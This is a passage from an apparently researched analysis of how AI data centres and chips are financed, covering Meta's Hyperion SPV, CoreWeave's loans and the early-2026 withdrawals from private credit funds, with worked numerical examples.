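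The central bank's diagram shows the joint venture selling the bonds, but their issuer, Beignet, appears to be the company through which Blue Owl holds its 80 percent stake. The debt is also larger than Blue Owl's 80 percent share of the 27 billion dollars, which is 21.6 billion. The extra borrowing probably covers interest, because the bonds pay 6.58 percent, or about 1.8 billion dollars a year, and Meta's rent does not start until June 2029.

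From then on, the rent pays the interest and gradually repays the bonds, which have a life of about 24 years according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026). Meta's initial leases last only four years, according to its *Quarterly report on Form 10-Q* (2026) for the three months to March. Their total rent is 12.31 billion dollars, or about 3.1 billion a year, and the total is less than half of the bond debt. Meta can renew the leases up to a total of 20 years. High Yield Harry's newsletter *Credit's role in the AI Buildout* describes five successive four-year terms, so Meta could first leave in 2033, after four years, and then after 8, 12 or 16 years.

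Few investors would lend for 24 years against a four-year lease alone, so Meta added a residual value guarantee. The guarantee's threshold starts at about 28 billion dollars and falls over time. If Meta ends or does not renew a lease and certain other conditions hold, it pays the difference between the threshold for that property and its market value, up to a cap. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, including all four exit dates. At each date, bondholders can look to Meta for either another four years of rent or a payment under the guarantee.

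If Meta leaves, Beignet sells the campus and repays the bondholders first and Blue Owl second, according to Miller's (2026) *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC*, which draws on S&P and the Wall Street Journal. If the price does not cover the bonds plus Blue Owl's investment and a profit, Meta pays the difference. Miller is a lawyer for two groups that oppose the project's power plants, but this part of her account fits Meta's own description.

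Meta also carries some of the construction risk. It pays for overruns beyond 105 percent of the budget, and if the campus opens late, it still owes full rent and gets credits back gradually, according to findvalue23 in *Study*, another newsletter that draws on S&P's analysis.

At the end of March 2026, Meta put its maximum possible loss at 45.99 billion dollars, far more than 20 percent of the project. The figure is the sum of its existing stake of 2.37 billion, the rent, the money it still has to put in and the full guarantee. It is an extreme upper limit because it assumes that the campus becomes worthless and Meta pays the guarantee at its starting level.

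Meta's backing explains the high rating. According to The Information, S&P's analysts considered the project fairly risky before they took that support into account. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee led lenders to bid against one another.

### When a parent must count the debt

Under US accounting rules, a company consolidates a vehicle of this kind, adding the vehicle's assets and debts to its own, if it stands to gain or lose significantly from the vehicle and has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the vehicle's economic performance. A company with only a small shareholding can still meet both conditions. Meta clearly stands to lose significantly because it has guaranteed up to 28 billion dollars, so consolidation depends on whether it has that power.

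Meta concluded that it does not. It manages the construction and the property for the venture, but it does not control the decisions it considers most important, which are about finding later tenants and selling the properties.

Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for judgements the auditor found especially hard. EY called the assessment "especially challenging", as quoted in *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion piece in the financing trade magazine IFR. Another auditor could require consolidation in a similar deal, so Hyperion is an unreliable template.

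Meta's reasoning is open to objection because, as long as Meta occupies the campus, the venture's income depends mostly on whether Meta renews its lease, which Meta alone decides. New tenants and sales matter mainly after Meta leaves. In Meta's defence, a tenant's right to leave is not the same as control of the landlord's business. But the question of control is close enough that whether Meta's accounts include the 27 billion dollars of debt is a poor guide to its economic position.

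Consolidation concerns the vehicle's debt, while separate rules cover what Meta owes as a tenant. A tenant records a liability for its committed rent once the lease starts. Until then, the commitment appears only in the notes to its accounts. Tenants count a renewal only when it is "reasonably certain" and a guarantee payment only when it is "probable", according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026).

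Under those two thresholds, a tenant can leave both the later rent and the guarantee out of its accounts, even though it will almost certainly pay one or the other. Suppose it thinks it is 60 percent likely to renew, and expects the site to have lost much of its value if it doesn't. The later rent stays out because renewal is not reasonably certain, and the guarantee stays out because departure is not probable.

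At the end of March 2026, the only part of Hyperion on Meta's balance sheet was the 2.37 billion dollar stake. Meta disclosed the rent and the guarantee in the notes, where it also reported 182.88 billion dollars of leases that had not yet begun, about three times its long-term debt of 58.75 billion. If the lease total includes Hyperion's rent, as it should, Hyperion makes up about 7 percent of it. Most of Meta's unrecorded rent therefore comes from signed leases on sites that have not opened, and will move onto the balance sheet as those sites open.

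By the end of September, Meta's leases that had not yet begun had grown to 355.7 billion dollars and its long-term debt to about 80.9 billion, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's spending commitments. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together doubled their lease commitments to 969 billion dollars in 2025, and more than two-thirds of that was not yet on their balance sheets, according to figures from the rating agency Moody's reported by IFR. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt*, cites a higher figure for the same five companies from a study by the newspaper Nikkei and notes that all of it is legal.

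These totals cannot be compared directly with ordinary debt, because rent over 10 or 20 years includes the landlord's interest costs, while a company's reported debt leaves out the interest it will pay later.

### A 10 billion dollar data centre, owned and leased

Suppose a company wants a data centre that costs 10 billion dollars to build and will last 20 years. It can borrow the money at 5.5 percent and own the site, or lease the site from an SPV that borrows the 10 billion at 6.5 percent. Those rates are close to those on Meta's bonds and Hyperion's. In either case, the borrower repays the loan in equal yearly instalments over 20 years.

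The lease runs for four years at a time, and the rent just covers the SPV's instalments. If the tenant leaves early, it guarantees whatever the SPV still owes. The example leaves out tax, chips, interest during construction and the landlord's profit. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Owned with debt | Leased from the SPV |
|---|---|---|
| Balance sheet during construction | 10 of debt | nothing |
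| Balance sheet when the site opens | 10 of debt | 3.2 of lease liability |
| Cash paid each year | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Cost in the first year's accounts | 1.05 | 0.91 |
| Total paid if the company stays 20 years | 16.7 | 18.2 |

The 3.2 billion is the opening-day value of four years' rent and does not yet include the other 16 years. In the first year, the owner records 0.5 billion in depreciation on the building and 0.55 billion in interest, a total of 1.05 billion, which is more than the rent. Interest falls as the owner repays the loan, and by the last year owning costs only 0.54 billion.

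The central bank is only partly right that companies improve their profit margins by using SPVs to turn a one-off capital expenditure into rent. A company that builds its own site never charges the full 10 billion against a single year's profit. As the example shows, leasing improves total profit in the early years. But it reduces operating profit, which is calculated before interest, because the tenant subtracts 0.91 billion of rent and the owner subtracts only 0.5 billion of depreciation. The main gain is in cash and borrowing during construction, when the company avoids an outlay of 10 billion.

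If the company no longer needs the site after four years, the owner still owes 8.75 billion dollars on its loan, and the SPV owes 8.86 billion dollars on its loan.

| The site sells for | Owner, after repaying the loan | Tenant with a guarantee | Tenant without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | keeps 1.2 | owes nothing | owes nothing |
| 6 | owes 2.8 | owes 2.9 | owes nothing |
| 3 | owes 5.8 | owes 5.9 | owes nothing |

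With the guarantee, the tenant loses almost exactly as much as an owner would when prices fall, but does not gain when they rise. Without the guarantee, the SPV's investors would bear the loss and would want a much higher interest rate.

Hyperion is close to the version with a guarantee. Its threshold starts slightly above the bond debt, but the cap and the conditions leave investors with some risk, and Meta's 20 percent stake would give Meta part of any gain. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), by Clifford Chance, a law firm that advised on Hyperion, puts it among the deals in which the bond "tracks the tenant's own credit". Bonds get high-yield ratings, below investment grade, when the tenant's support is missing or comes late.

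The rating agencies disagree about how to treat the guarantee. S&P, which Beignet hired to analyse the deal, does not add the guarantee to Meta's debt because an outside appraiser valued the campus well above the threshold. Moody's warned in February 2026 that it might adjust the debt of companies that use such leases, and one of its analysts told IFR that the accounting did not match the deal's expected economics.

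Moody's has the better argument on this point. An appraisal made when demand is strong is a poor guide to the campus's price if Meta later decides to leave. As Miller points out, Meta would most likely leave because demand for AI was weak, which would also lower the campus's value.

### CoreWeave's loans against chips

CoreWeave does not have Meta's profits or credit rating, and its chip financing works differently from Hyperion's. According to the central bank, CoreWeave sets up and manages an SPV that buys chips from Nvidia and rents them to CoreWeave. The SPV then sells non-bank investors asset-backed securities (ABS) tied to the chips and the rent.

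The deals that CoreWeave and its lawyers have announced are delayed draw term loans. Lenders promise a fixed sum, which CoreWeave draws in stages as it buys equipment and repays by a set date. One such loan, for 2.6 billion dollars in July 2025, pays for equipment to serve OpenAI under a long-term agreement, according to Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that represented the lenders.

ABS are common elsewhere in the industry, mostly for finished data centres with paying tenants. According to S&P Global, companies raised about 50 billion dollars through these ABS and similar bonds backed by commercial mortgages between 2021 and September 2025. Reuters reported a similar estimate from Bank of America, which put ABS for digital infrastructure at 82 billion dollars, with data centres accounting for 63 percent, or about 52 billion.

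Term loans and ABS differ little in how they are repaid, since either can depend on a defined set of assets and contracts. The income behind CoreWeave's loans comes from its customers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) examined the company's filed contracts in the newsletter *CoreWeave* and found that specific customer contracts secure each loan. One loan advanced 90 percent on one class of contract and 75 percent on the next, reportedly those with Microsoft and OpenAI. The cash from each deal goes to lenders first.

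Lenders can therefore charge a rate closer to what the customer would pay than to what CoreWeave would. In March 2026 an $8.5 billion loan became the first of its kind with an investment-grade rating, A3 from Moody's (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Part of it carries a fixed rate of about 5.9 percent, according to Converge Digest. A $3.1 billion loan that depends on two other customer contracts was rated Ba2, below investment grade, according to CoreWeave. The same company ran both sites, so the customers' credit and the terms of each deal probably account for most of the difference in ratings.

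Cape Fear Advisors stresses that the customer has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers the computing power. A late data centre can therefore hurt the lenders even when the customer has plenty of money.

The central bank's mistake about who lends matters more than its use of the term ABS. Its diagram shows only non-banks, such as pension funds, private credit funds and venture capital funds. *CoreWeave* (Chowdhry, 2025) lists ten banks for the July 2025 loan, including Morgan Stanley, MUFG, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Société Générale. If they had split the 2.6 billion dollars equally, each would have lent 260 million, which is small for banks of that size, and they may have sold some of the debt. But the central bank's reassurance rests partly on banks having a minor role, and banks were among the lenders in one of its two examples.

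CoreWeave's loans are also a doubtful example of off-balance-sheet financing. If CoreWeave sets up and manages the vehicle, as the central bank says, it has the power over it that the consolidation test requires, and would normally have to include the debt in its own accounts. The separate vehicle lets CoreWeave offer lenders a claim on assets kept apart from the rest of its business.

### Chips as collateral

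Chips lose value much faster than buildings because newer models do more work for the same electricity. As a rough guide to the pace, Meta recorded $4.38 billion of depreciation in the first quarter of 2026 on servers and network equipment that originally cost about $102 billion. That implies a useful life of just under six years.

A lender that takes chips as collateral can protect itself by requiring repayment before the customer's contract ends. CoreWeave's earlier loans worked that way. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) describes a change in August 2026, when CoreWeave took a loan lasting about five years, backed by customer contracts that average about three. Repayment in the loan's final two years depends on CoreWeave finding someone to rent chips that are already three years old. Kirkland, which advised CoreWeave, presents the change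 as a sign of lenders' confidence in long-term demand.

The lenders' risk depends on how fast the chips lose value, as an example with invented figures shows. Lenders provide 900 million dollars against chips that cost 1 billion, and CoreWeave repays 180 million a year. When the contracts end after three years, it still owes 360 million. If the chips have lost 20 percent of their value each year, they are worth 512 million, which covers the debt. At 30 percent a year they are worth 343 million, slightly less than the debt. At 40 percent they are worth 216 million, leaving the lenders 144 million short unless CoreWeave can repay them from other funds.

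Customers who don't renew would probably leave because computing power had become cheap or plentiful, which would also lower the price of used chips.

Hyperion's investors have less direct exposure to ageing chips because their money pays for buildings and power equipment, but the chips still affect them through the lease. Data centre tenants used to sign initial leases of 10 to 15 years. Fear that chips will quickly become obsolete, along with doubts about AI's profits, has cut some initial terms to four years, according to IFR. Landlords then ask for guarantees to make up for the shorter leases.

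### The companies' reasons and the complaint of opacity

Meta's main reasons for Hyperion are speed and flexibility. The company said in its announcement that the short leases give it long-term strategic flexibility, while Blue Owl can supply money on a very large scale. The need for outside money has grown. Analysts expected capital expenditure to take up 94 percent of the five largest cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026, up from 40 percent in 2023, according to PIMCO figures in International Banker's *Financing the AI Boom* (2026). However, four of the five still had very little net debt.

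The flexibility is useful to Meta because it may want a different site in 2033, and the guarantee costs it nothing if the campus is still worth more than the threshold. But the option makes borrowing more expensive. Hyperion's bonds cost 6.58 percent when Meta's own bonds due in 2053 yielded 5.44 percent. findvalue23 estimates the extra cost at about 6.5 billion dollars over 24 years. That is too high because the rent gradually repays the debt, but the actual cost is probably still in the billions. The price of the new bonds rose by about a tenth soon after the sale, which suggests investors would have accepted a lower rate.

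CoreWeave justifies its loans differently, saying they reduce its cost of capital. This is convincing, because a company with a weak credit rating can borrow more cheaply against a strong customer's promise to pay. Meta already had access to cheaper money, so its willingness to pay more suggests that it valued keeping the debt off its balance sheet. In 2026 it repeated the structure with BlackRock for a campus in El Paso.

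The central bank argues that SPVs disclose too little for investors to notice the huge debts the parent really carries. In Hyperion's case, this is overstated. Meta's October 2025 announcement mentioned a capped payment without giving the amount, but its March 2026 accounts give the rent, the threshold and the maximum loss. Investors can find the debt-like obligations in the notes, though not the yearly schedule by which the guarantee falls or the full conditions for payment. Those who look only at the debt total will miss the whole arrangement.

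The BIS analysis calls such deals "shadow borrowing" and identifies a risk to banks, which provide funding lines to the vehicles. Problems could spread to the banks if a vehicle cannot refinance its debt or if private lenders pull back. Fuller notes in Meta's accounts would not remove this risk. The mortgage SPVs of 2008 had similar funding lines, but the analysis does not give the size of the current ones.

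People who hold none of the bonds may also bear some of the risk. On 20 August 2025 Louisiana's utility regulator approved three gas power plants for Hyperion, projected to cost 3.2 billion dollars. The electricity contract runs for 15 years. Beignet registered as a company in Delaware on the same day, and two months later Meta announced leases it could leave after four years. Miller asked the regulator to investigate whether anyone had misled it. The company that signed the electricity contract had been a Meta subsidiary and now belonged to the new venture, and Miller argued that it was no longer clear who would pay if the contract ended early. If it did, the remaining cost of the plants could fall on other electricity customers in Louisiana.

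## Early 2026: investors withdraw from private credit funds

Blue Owl, Meta's partner in the Hyperion data centre, also runs funds that lend to mid-sized American companies. Between January and March 2026, investors in those funds, and in similar ones run by Blackstone, BlackRock, Apollo and Cliffwater, asked for much more of their money back than the funds normally pay out in a quarter. The Central Bank of the Republic of China (Taiwan) attributed the requests to generative AI, which produces text and computer code. The technology threatened conventional software companies, which had borrowed heavily from private credit lenders.

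### Software loans

A conventional software company sells subscriptions, often priced by the number of people who use the product. The central bank describes two threats to that income. AI makes software cheaper and faster to write, which increases competition, and it lets customers do the same work with fewer staff, so they need fewer licences.

Software makes up about 20 percent of the portfolios of business development companies (BDCs), according to Barclays figures that the central bank cites. For BDCs that raise money from the public, Morgan Stanley put the wider information technology sector's share at about 28 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

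Debt funded an average of 53 percent of listed BDCs' assets in 2024. As a rough example, suppose a BDC with that share of debt holds 100 million dollars of loans, including 20 million to software companies. Investors' money funds the other 47 million. If the software loans lose a quarter of their value, investors lose 5 million dollars, a little more than a tenth of their money, and the BDC's own lenders lose nothing.

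Actual losses in early 2026 were much smaller. The Blackstone Private Credit Fund (BCRED) had a portfolio of more than 80 billion dollars. BCRED's *Q1 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that its software loans averaged 37 percent of the borrower's value when BCRED made them. After a sharp fall in software shares, BCRED estimated that these borrowers were still worth about twice what they owed. If its debt had not changed, a business worth 100 million dollars at the time of the loan would now be worth about 74 million and owe 37 million. Its owners would have lost about 26 million, but the business would still be worth enough to repay the lender.

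Loans in non-accrual rose from 0.6 to 2.4 percent of BCRED's portfolio in three months. A lender puts a loan in non-accrual, and stops counting its interest as income, when it doubts the borrower will pay. Most of the increase came from Medallia, which sells customer-feedback software, and Affordable Care, a dental business. BCRED valued Medallia's debt at about 60 cents on the dollar. But earnings at its software borrowers as a whole were growing by a low double-digit percentage, faster than in the rest of the portfolio. The letter is partly meant to keep investors in the fund, but its figures suggest that investors feared future defaults more than existing ones.

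### How a semi-liquid fund works

An ordinary American mutual fund must pay investors who withdraw their money, generally within seven days, according to *Tender Offer Funds*, a guide by the law firm Dechert. It may therefore hold no more than 15 percent of its net assets in investments that are hard to sell. Private loans run for years and have no ready market, so a fund that holds mostly private loans cannot pay investors that quickly. It can instead be a semi-liquid fund, which allows withdrawals only on set dates and up to a set share of its assets, usually 5 percent a quarter.

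A fund's legal form determines whether it must offer to buy back investors' shares. BCRED and most similar BDCs make tender offers, in which the board decides each quarter whether to buy back shares and how many. The board can shrink or pause these offers to protect investors who stay. Cliffwater's fund is an interval fund, which must offer to buy back at least 5 percent of its shares every quarter. Investors can buy shares on any working day, according to Cliffwater's *CCLFX Fact Page Feb 2026* (2026), but can sell them back to the fund only once a quarter.

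Both kinds of fund can raise a 5 percent offer to 7 percent at short notice. A BDC's board can raise the offer further by changing its terms. Around the end of 2025, Blue Owl's technology fund raised its offer to about 19 percent of its shares and met requests for 15.4 percent in full, according to AltsWire's *Blue Owl BDCs Complete Share Repurchases Totaling More Than $1.5 Billion* (2026).

Funds usually limit withdrawals to 5 percent of shares a quarter, which is close to the rate at which their loans fall due. BCRED's borrowers repaid 2.6 billion dollars in the first quarter of 2026, and 5 percent of its shares were worth about 2.4 billion. The fund could have covered withdrawals at that limit from repayments alone, but it would have had almost nothing left for new loans.

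### Requests for 9 percent and a limit of 5

Suppose a fund has 1 billion dollars from investors and 800 million in borrowed money, and has lent out all 1.8 billion. It limits withdrawals to 5 percent of investors' money each quarter, and investors ask to withdraw 9 percent.

The requests come to 90 million dollars and the fund pays 50 million. It divides the money in proportion to the requests, so everyone gets five-ninths of the amount they requested. An investor who asked for 90,000 dollars receives 50,000. The other 40,000 stays in the fund, where it can still gain or lose value, and the investor has to ask for it again three months later.

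By then the fund has 950 million dollars of investors' money and can pay 47.5 million. What the investor gets depends on how many others ask:

| Total requests in the second quarter | Fund pays | Investor receives | Investor still waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million (only those left over) | 40 million | 40,000 | nothing |
| 90 million | 47.5 million | 21,111 | 18,889 |
| 190 million | 47.5 million | 10,000 | 30,000 |

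If nobody else takes fright, the limit delays the investor by one quarter. If many do, the wait could last for years.

Paying withdrawal requests in proportion to their size also rewards investors who ask early and ask for more than they need. An investor who needs 50,000 dollars and expects the fund to pay 56 percent of each request has to ask for about 90,000. Very high request figures therefore probably overstate how much investors want to withdraw, though it is hard to know by how much.

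Without a limit on withdrawals, the imaginary fund could still meet requests for 9 percent by borrowing 90 million dollars, which would raise its debt from 0.8 to about 0.98 times its investors' money. But if investors asked for 40.7 percent, as they did at one Blue Owl fund, borrowing the 407 million dollars would leave the fund owing 1.207 billion against 593 million of investors' money. That is just over the two-to-one maximum that US rules set for a BDC. The fund would have to sell loans instead, to buyers who knew it needed cash, and the investors who stayed would bear any loss on the sale.

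BlackRock's HPS Corporate Lending Fund (HLEND), a 26 billion dollar BDC, closely matched the example. Investors asked to redeem 9.3 percent of its shares, worth about 1.2 billion dollars, but the fund limited redemptions to 5 percent, according to Bloomberg's *BlackRock $26 Billion Private Credit Fund Limits Withdrawals* (2026). It bought back about 54 percent of the shares investors submitted and paid 610.8 million dollars about eight weeks later, without interest, according to AltsWire's *HPS Corporate Lending Fund Pays $610.8M in Q1 Tender* (2026). This was the first time HLEND had needed to limit withdrawals since its launch in January 2022.

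### The withdrawals of January to March

The table gives first-quarter requests and payments as a percentage of each fund's shares, along with the figures in the central bank's March paper.

| Fund | Requested | Paid | Central bank's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackstone's BCRED | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| BlackRock's HLEND | 9.3 | 5 | 9.3 |
| Apollo Debt Solutions | 11.2 | about 5 | not given |
| Cliffwater Corporate Lending Fund | about 14 | 7 | over 7 |
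| Blue Owl Credit Income | 21.9 | 5 | not given |
| Blue Owl Technology Income | 40.7 | 5 | not given |

The central bank's figures for Blackstone and BlackRock are correct, but its figure for Cliffwater is about half the final total. It matches an early press report, published before the deadline for withdrawal requests and repeated in Private Equity Wire's *Cliffwater flagship private credit fund faces redemption requests above 7%*. Requests eventually totalled about 14 percent, and Cliffwater paid 7 percent, which its chief executive called the "regulatory maximum", according to AltsWire's *Private Credit Funds Face Rising Redemption Requests as Cliffwater Caps Withdrawals* (2026). On 18 March, the day before the central bank published its paper, a rating agency lowered its outlook for the fund to negative because of the large payouts, according to Newsquawk's *Cliffwater Corporate Lending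 Fund 'A' rating affirmed; Outlook revised to Negative* (2026).

The two highest figures came out too late for the central bank to use. Binnie (2026) reported for Reuters on 2 April that Blue Owl would limit withdrawals from both funds to 5 percent.

Excluding Apollo's, the requests in the table total roughly 15 billion dollars, only around 1 percent of American private credit. The withdrawals were still a serious problem for these funds, which paid about half the amount requested.

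The first large move of the year came on 18 February, when Blue Owl (2026) announced that three of its BDCs would sell $1.4 billion of loans to four North American pension and insurance investors at 99.7 percent of face value. Internet software and services made up 13 percent of the loans, the largest share of any industry.

Only part of the sale was meant to meet withdrawals, though the central bank describes the sale as a way to do so. Blue Owl Capital Corporation II (OBDC II) sold 600 million dollars of loans, about a third of its investments, to repay debt and return up to 30 percent of the fund's net value to investors. The other BDCs planned to use their 800 million dollars to repay debt. One of them trades on the New York Stock Exchange, where investors leave by selling their shares to someone else.

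OBDC II also ended its quarterly buybacks. Its investors would receive about 30 percent that quarter instead of the 5 percent they had expected, but they could no longer request withdrawals, and the board would decide the timing and size of later payments. Bloomberg's *Blue Owl Halts Redemptions on Private Credit Retail Fund* (2026) fairly presented this as a restriction on withdrawals, and Blue Owl's description of it as a "significant liquidity event" was also fair.

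The sale price is some evidence that the loans were sound, although Blue Owl chose which ones to sell. Two days later the investment firms Saba and Cox said they would offer to buy shares in Blue Owl's BDCs at 20 to 35 percent below their stated value. Investors in OBDC II sold the two firms less than 1 percent of the shares, according to Bloomberg's *Blue Owl BDC Investors Rebuff Boaz Weinstein's Buyout Offer* (2026). Investors wanted their money back at full value, but hardly any were worried enough to sell at that discount.

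Blackstone's BCRED was the only fund in the table to meet all redemption requests in full. Investors asked to redeem 7.9 percent of its shares, worth around $3.8 billion by the estimate in Bloomberg's *Blackstone Private Credit Fund Hit by Record Redemptions* (2026). The fund raised its offer to buy back shares to 7 percent. To cover the rest, Blackstone put about $250 million and its employees about $150 million into a feeder fund, which collects money for BCRED, according to a filing by BCRED (2026).

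New investors also brought in 1.9 billion dollars during the quarter. Morningstar put BCRED's net withdrawals at 1.7 billion dollars, the most since the fund began in 2021. It considered the 7 percent rule the obstacle, rather than a shortage of cash.

Limited evidence suggests that paying withdrawal requests in full does not calm investors. After Blue Owl's technology fund met every request in one quarter, requests rose from 15.4 to 40.7 percent in the next. Requests at BCRED rose to about 10 percent in the second quarter, when the fund kept to its 5 percent limit. But worries about AI were growing over the same months, so requests might have risen whatever the funds did.

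Craig Packer, who heads Blue Owl's BDCs, said that negative sentiment had "intensified as peers have reported tender results". If so, investors were reacting to news of withdrawals from other funds rather than to losses the funds shared. About 90 percent of the roughly 90,000 shareholders in Blue Owl Credit Income did not ask to withdraw money, and 1 percent made most of the requests, according to AltsWire's *Blue Owl's OCIC Absorbs $988M in Q1 Redemptions as NAV Holds* (2026). This looks more like large investors leaving than a general panic.

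### Bank credit lines

At the end of March, BCRED reported more than $15 billion of available liquidity in cash and unused borrowing capacity. Banks probably provide much of that credit. Berrospide and colleagues examined credit lines BDCs had disclosed by early 2024 and found that American banks led half of the loans and foreign banks about 30 percent. Blackstone was among the largest borrowers.

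Berrospide and colleagues based their main figures on confidential reports in which the largest US banks list every corporate loan above $1 million. They searched the reports for BDCs by name and tax number, and for private credit funds by manager name and phrases such as "direct lending". They found 99 BDCs, which held more than 90 percent of all BDC assets, and 201 private credit funds.

At the end of 2024 the banks had promised these borrowers about 96 billion dollars (56 billion for BDCs and 40 billion for private credit funds), up from about 8 billion in early 2013. The 2024 total was 4 percent of the 2.29 trillion dollars that the banks had promised to all non-bank financial firms, a share the central bank described as fairly low.

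The loans also looked safe. Their average credit rating was BBB, which is investment grade, and payments were late on only 0.5 percent of the loans to BDCs and 0.7 percent of those to private credit funds. The banks' lending commitments equalled about 7 percent of their regulatory capital. Five of the biggest American banks had made about 60 percent of these commitments, but different banks mostly lent to different funds, so trouble at one fund would not affect every bank equally. However, the ratings come from the banks' own assessments, and the data end more than a year before the withdrawals.

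The 4 percent figure is probably too low for 2026. Leigh and colleagues used newer reports in which banks themselves sort their non-bank borrowers into categories. By March 2026, banks had committed nearly $1.3 trillion to private equity funds and "business credit intermediaries", or 48 percent of their commitments to non-bank financial firms. Earlier estimates for private equity and private credit were close to $300 billion.

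The new category is much wider than private credit. It also includes collateralised loan obligations and vehicles that issue asset-backed securities, so the share for private credit alone is between 4 and 48 percent. Banks were losing very little on this lending, as only about 0.1 percent of loans to non-bank financial firms were overdue or in default, compared with 1.4 percent of ordinary business loans. Leigh and colleagues published their note in July, too late for the central bank's paper, although banks had been reporting the underlying data since the end of 2024.

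### How a fund's trouble can reach a bank

Acharya and colleagues (2026) examined how even a safe loan can cause trouble if the borrower draws it at a bad time. *Transformed Intermediation*, their New York Fed staff report, which the central bank summarised, argues that risky lending has changed form rather than simply moved from banks to non-banks. Since the 2008 crisis, private credit firms and other non-banks have taken the junior claims on risky companies, while banks lend to the non-banks through senior loans and credit lines. The non-banks use this money to buy junior claims, hold loans temporarily before packaging or selling them, and manage their cash.

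The paper finds empirically that shocks to non-banks spill over to the banks that give them credit lines, particularly in times of stress. Credit risk, the danger that a borrower will not repay, leaves the bank but returns as liquidity risk, the danger that the bank will have to hand over a lot of cash at short notice.

Suppose a software company borrows 100 million dollars and later fails, and its lender recovers 60 million. If the lender is a bank, it loses 40 million. If the lender is a private credit fund that raised 50 million from investors and borrowed 50 million from a bank, the bank gets all its money back and the investors lose 40 million.

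The fund also has an unused credit line from the bank. Before the company fails, worried investors ask to withdraw 15 million dollars, and the fund draws on the line to pay them. The bank has to find that cash, probably in a week when other funds want cash too, and is now owed 65 million. When the company fails and the fund recovers 60 million, the investors who left early lose nothing, the bank loses 5 million, and the investors who stayed lose their remaining 35 million.

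A loss of this kind is much less likely than the example implies, because a real fund holds hundreds of loans and banks usually let it draw only up to a certain share of the loans' value. The withdrawal limits that frustrated investors in early 2026 also protected the banks that lend to the funds. If the fund in the example had paid out only 5 percent of its investors' money, it would have drawn 2.5 million dollars, and the bank would have recovered everything.

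Berrospide and colleagues view the same arrangement more favourably. They see it as partly an efficient division of work, in which private credit funds make long-term loans with long-term money and banks supply cash when the funds need it. This does not really contradict Acharya and colleagues, because the danger they describe depends on many kinds of non-banks needing cash at the same time, a scenario Berrospide and colleagues left out of their calculation.

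Berrospide and colleagues describe another way for risk to return to banks. A bank can pay a credit fund to take the first losses on some of the bank's loans, which reduces the capital the bank needs. If banks also lend to that fund, part of the risk stays in the banking system.

None of this had happened on a noticeable scale by March 2026. The central bank found that the withdrawals had not directly caused a crisis at traditional banks, but warned that funds might draw on their bank credit lines at the same time and drain the banks' cash. It listed other weaknesses in private credit, including slow and opaque valuations, several layers of borrowing on the same assets, looser lending standards and a growing number of individual investors. Some private credit funds had also been sold in Taiwan.

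### The same lenders finance AI

Private credit had supplied 170 billion dollars for AI in 2025, so the withdrawals mattered to AI companies. AI was also damaging the private credit industry's loans to software companies. The central bank pointed out that pressure on non-bank lenders could slow the building of data centres.

A lender to both software companies and AI data centres is partly hedged. If AI succeeds, some of the software companies fail, but the data centres' tenants can pay their rent. If AI disappoints, the software companies do better. But the gains and losses may come at different times. Software companies can get into trouble while the data centres are still under construction, and investors may ask for their money back long before it is clear whether the AI loans will be repaid.

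Most of the money in private credit cannot be withdrawn that quickly, however. Institutions such as pension funds provide about 80 percent of it, according to BCRED, and many of them commit it for years. The quarter of BCRED's record withdrawals was also one of the best ever for new money from institutions at Blackstone's credit business.

Withdrawals also do not undo deals that are already funded. Hyperion's bondholders can sell their bonds to other investors, but they cannot demand early repayment just because they are nervous about software. Withdrawals put pressure on companies that still have to borrow. CoreWeave, which takes out new loans for new batches of chips, is more exposed than Meta, which can sell ordinary bonds if private lenders pull back.

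## 19 March 2026: why the central bank thought a systemic crisis unlikely

BlackRock's HLEND fund had just limited withdrawals for the first time when the Central Bank of the Republic of China (Taiwan) published its paper. The central bank still concluded that the market's worries about AI financing "should not be directly equated with the 2008 global financial crisis". Its argument runs roughly as follows:

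1. AI companies set up today's special purpose vehicles (SPVs) and use them to build or buy AI infrastructure. Before 2008, banks set them up.
2. If the non-banks that fund AI have not borrowed heavily through the banking system, losses stay among the AI companies and their investors.
3. The big technology companies and chip suppliers are still in good operating and financial health.
4. The risks in the AI supply chain are therefore relatively limited, and the central bank does not expect them to cause a systemic crisis.

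The central bank set out its reasons for thinking a systemic crisis unlikely in a table, beside the events of 2008, when close ties between financial institutions spread mortgage losses around the world. Its conclusion also depends on an assumption, missing from the table, that a bust becomes a systemic crisis mainly by damaging banks. The central bank drew this assumption from its account of earlier bubbles.

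The condition about bank borrowing is easy to miss because the sentence about 2008 appears above the table without it. The central bank's slides, published the same day, state the argument more accurately by putting the condition and the conclusion in one sentence.

The central bank attributed the comparison between AI financing and the 2008 crisis to commentators, and the fear of a repeat to the market. The main similarity it accepted was the use of SPVs, and it immediately added that the systemic risk and its spread "may differ". Any summary that says the bank itself found the two alike is wrong. The paper's title makes this mistake easy because it compares AI financing with "other" major asset bubbles, which implies that AI is already one.

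### Property busts and technology busts

The central bank compared the busts in Japanese land and shares in the early 1990s, American internet shares in 2000, and American housing in 2007. In each case, it said, investors first found a reason for optimism, then a new way to invest drew in more people, credit grew, and speculators bought to sell quickly.

In Japan, the yen rose sharply after the Plaza Accord of 1985, an agreement between five governments to weaken the dollar, and money flowed into the country. The government loosened financial rules and cut property taxes. Banks could count unrealised gains on shares towards their required capital, so a rising stock market let them lend more. If a bank must hold 8 yen of capital for every 100 yen of loans, each yen of gains it counts supports another 12.5 yen of lending. Borrowers put much of the money into land and shares, which pushed prices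 up further. When prices fell, banks' capital shrank and they could lend less, which pushed prices down further.

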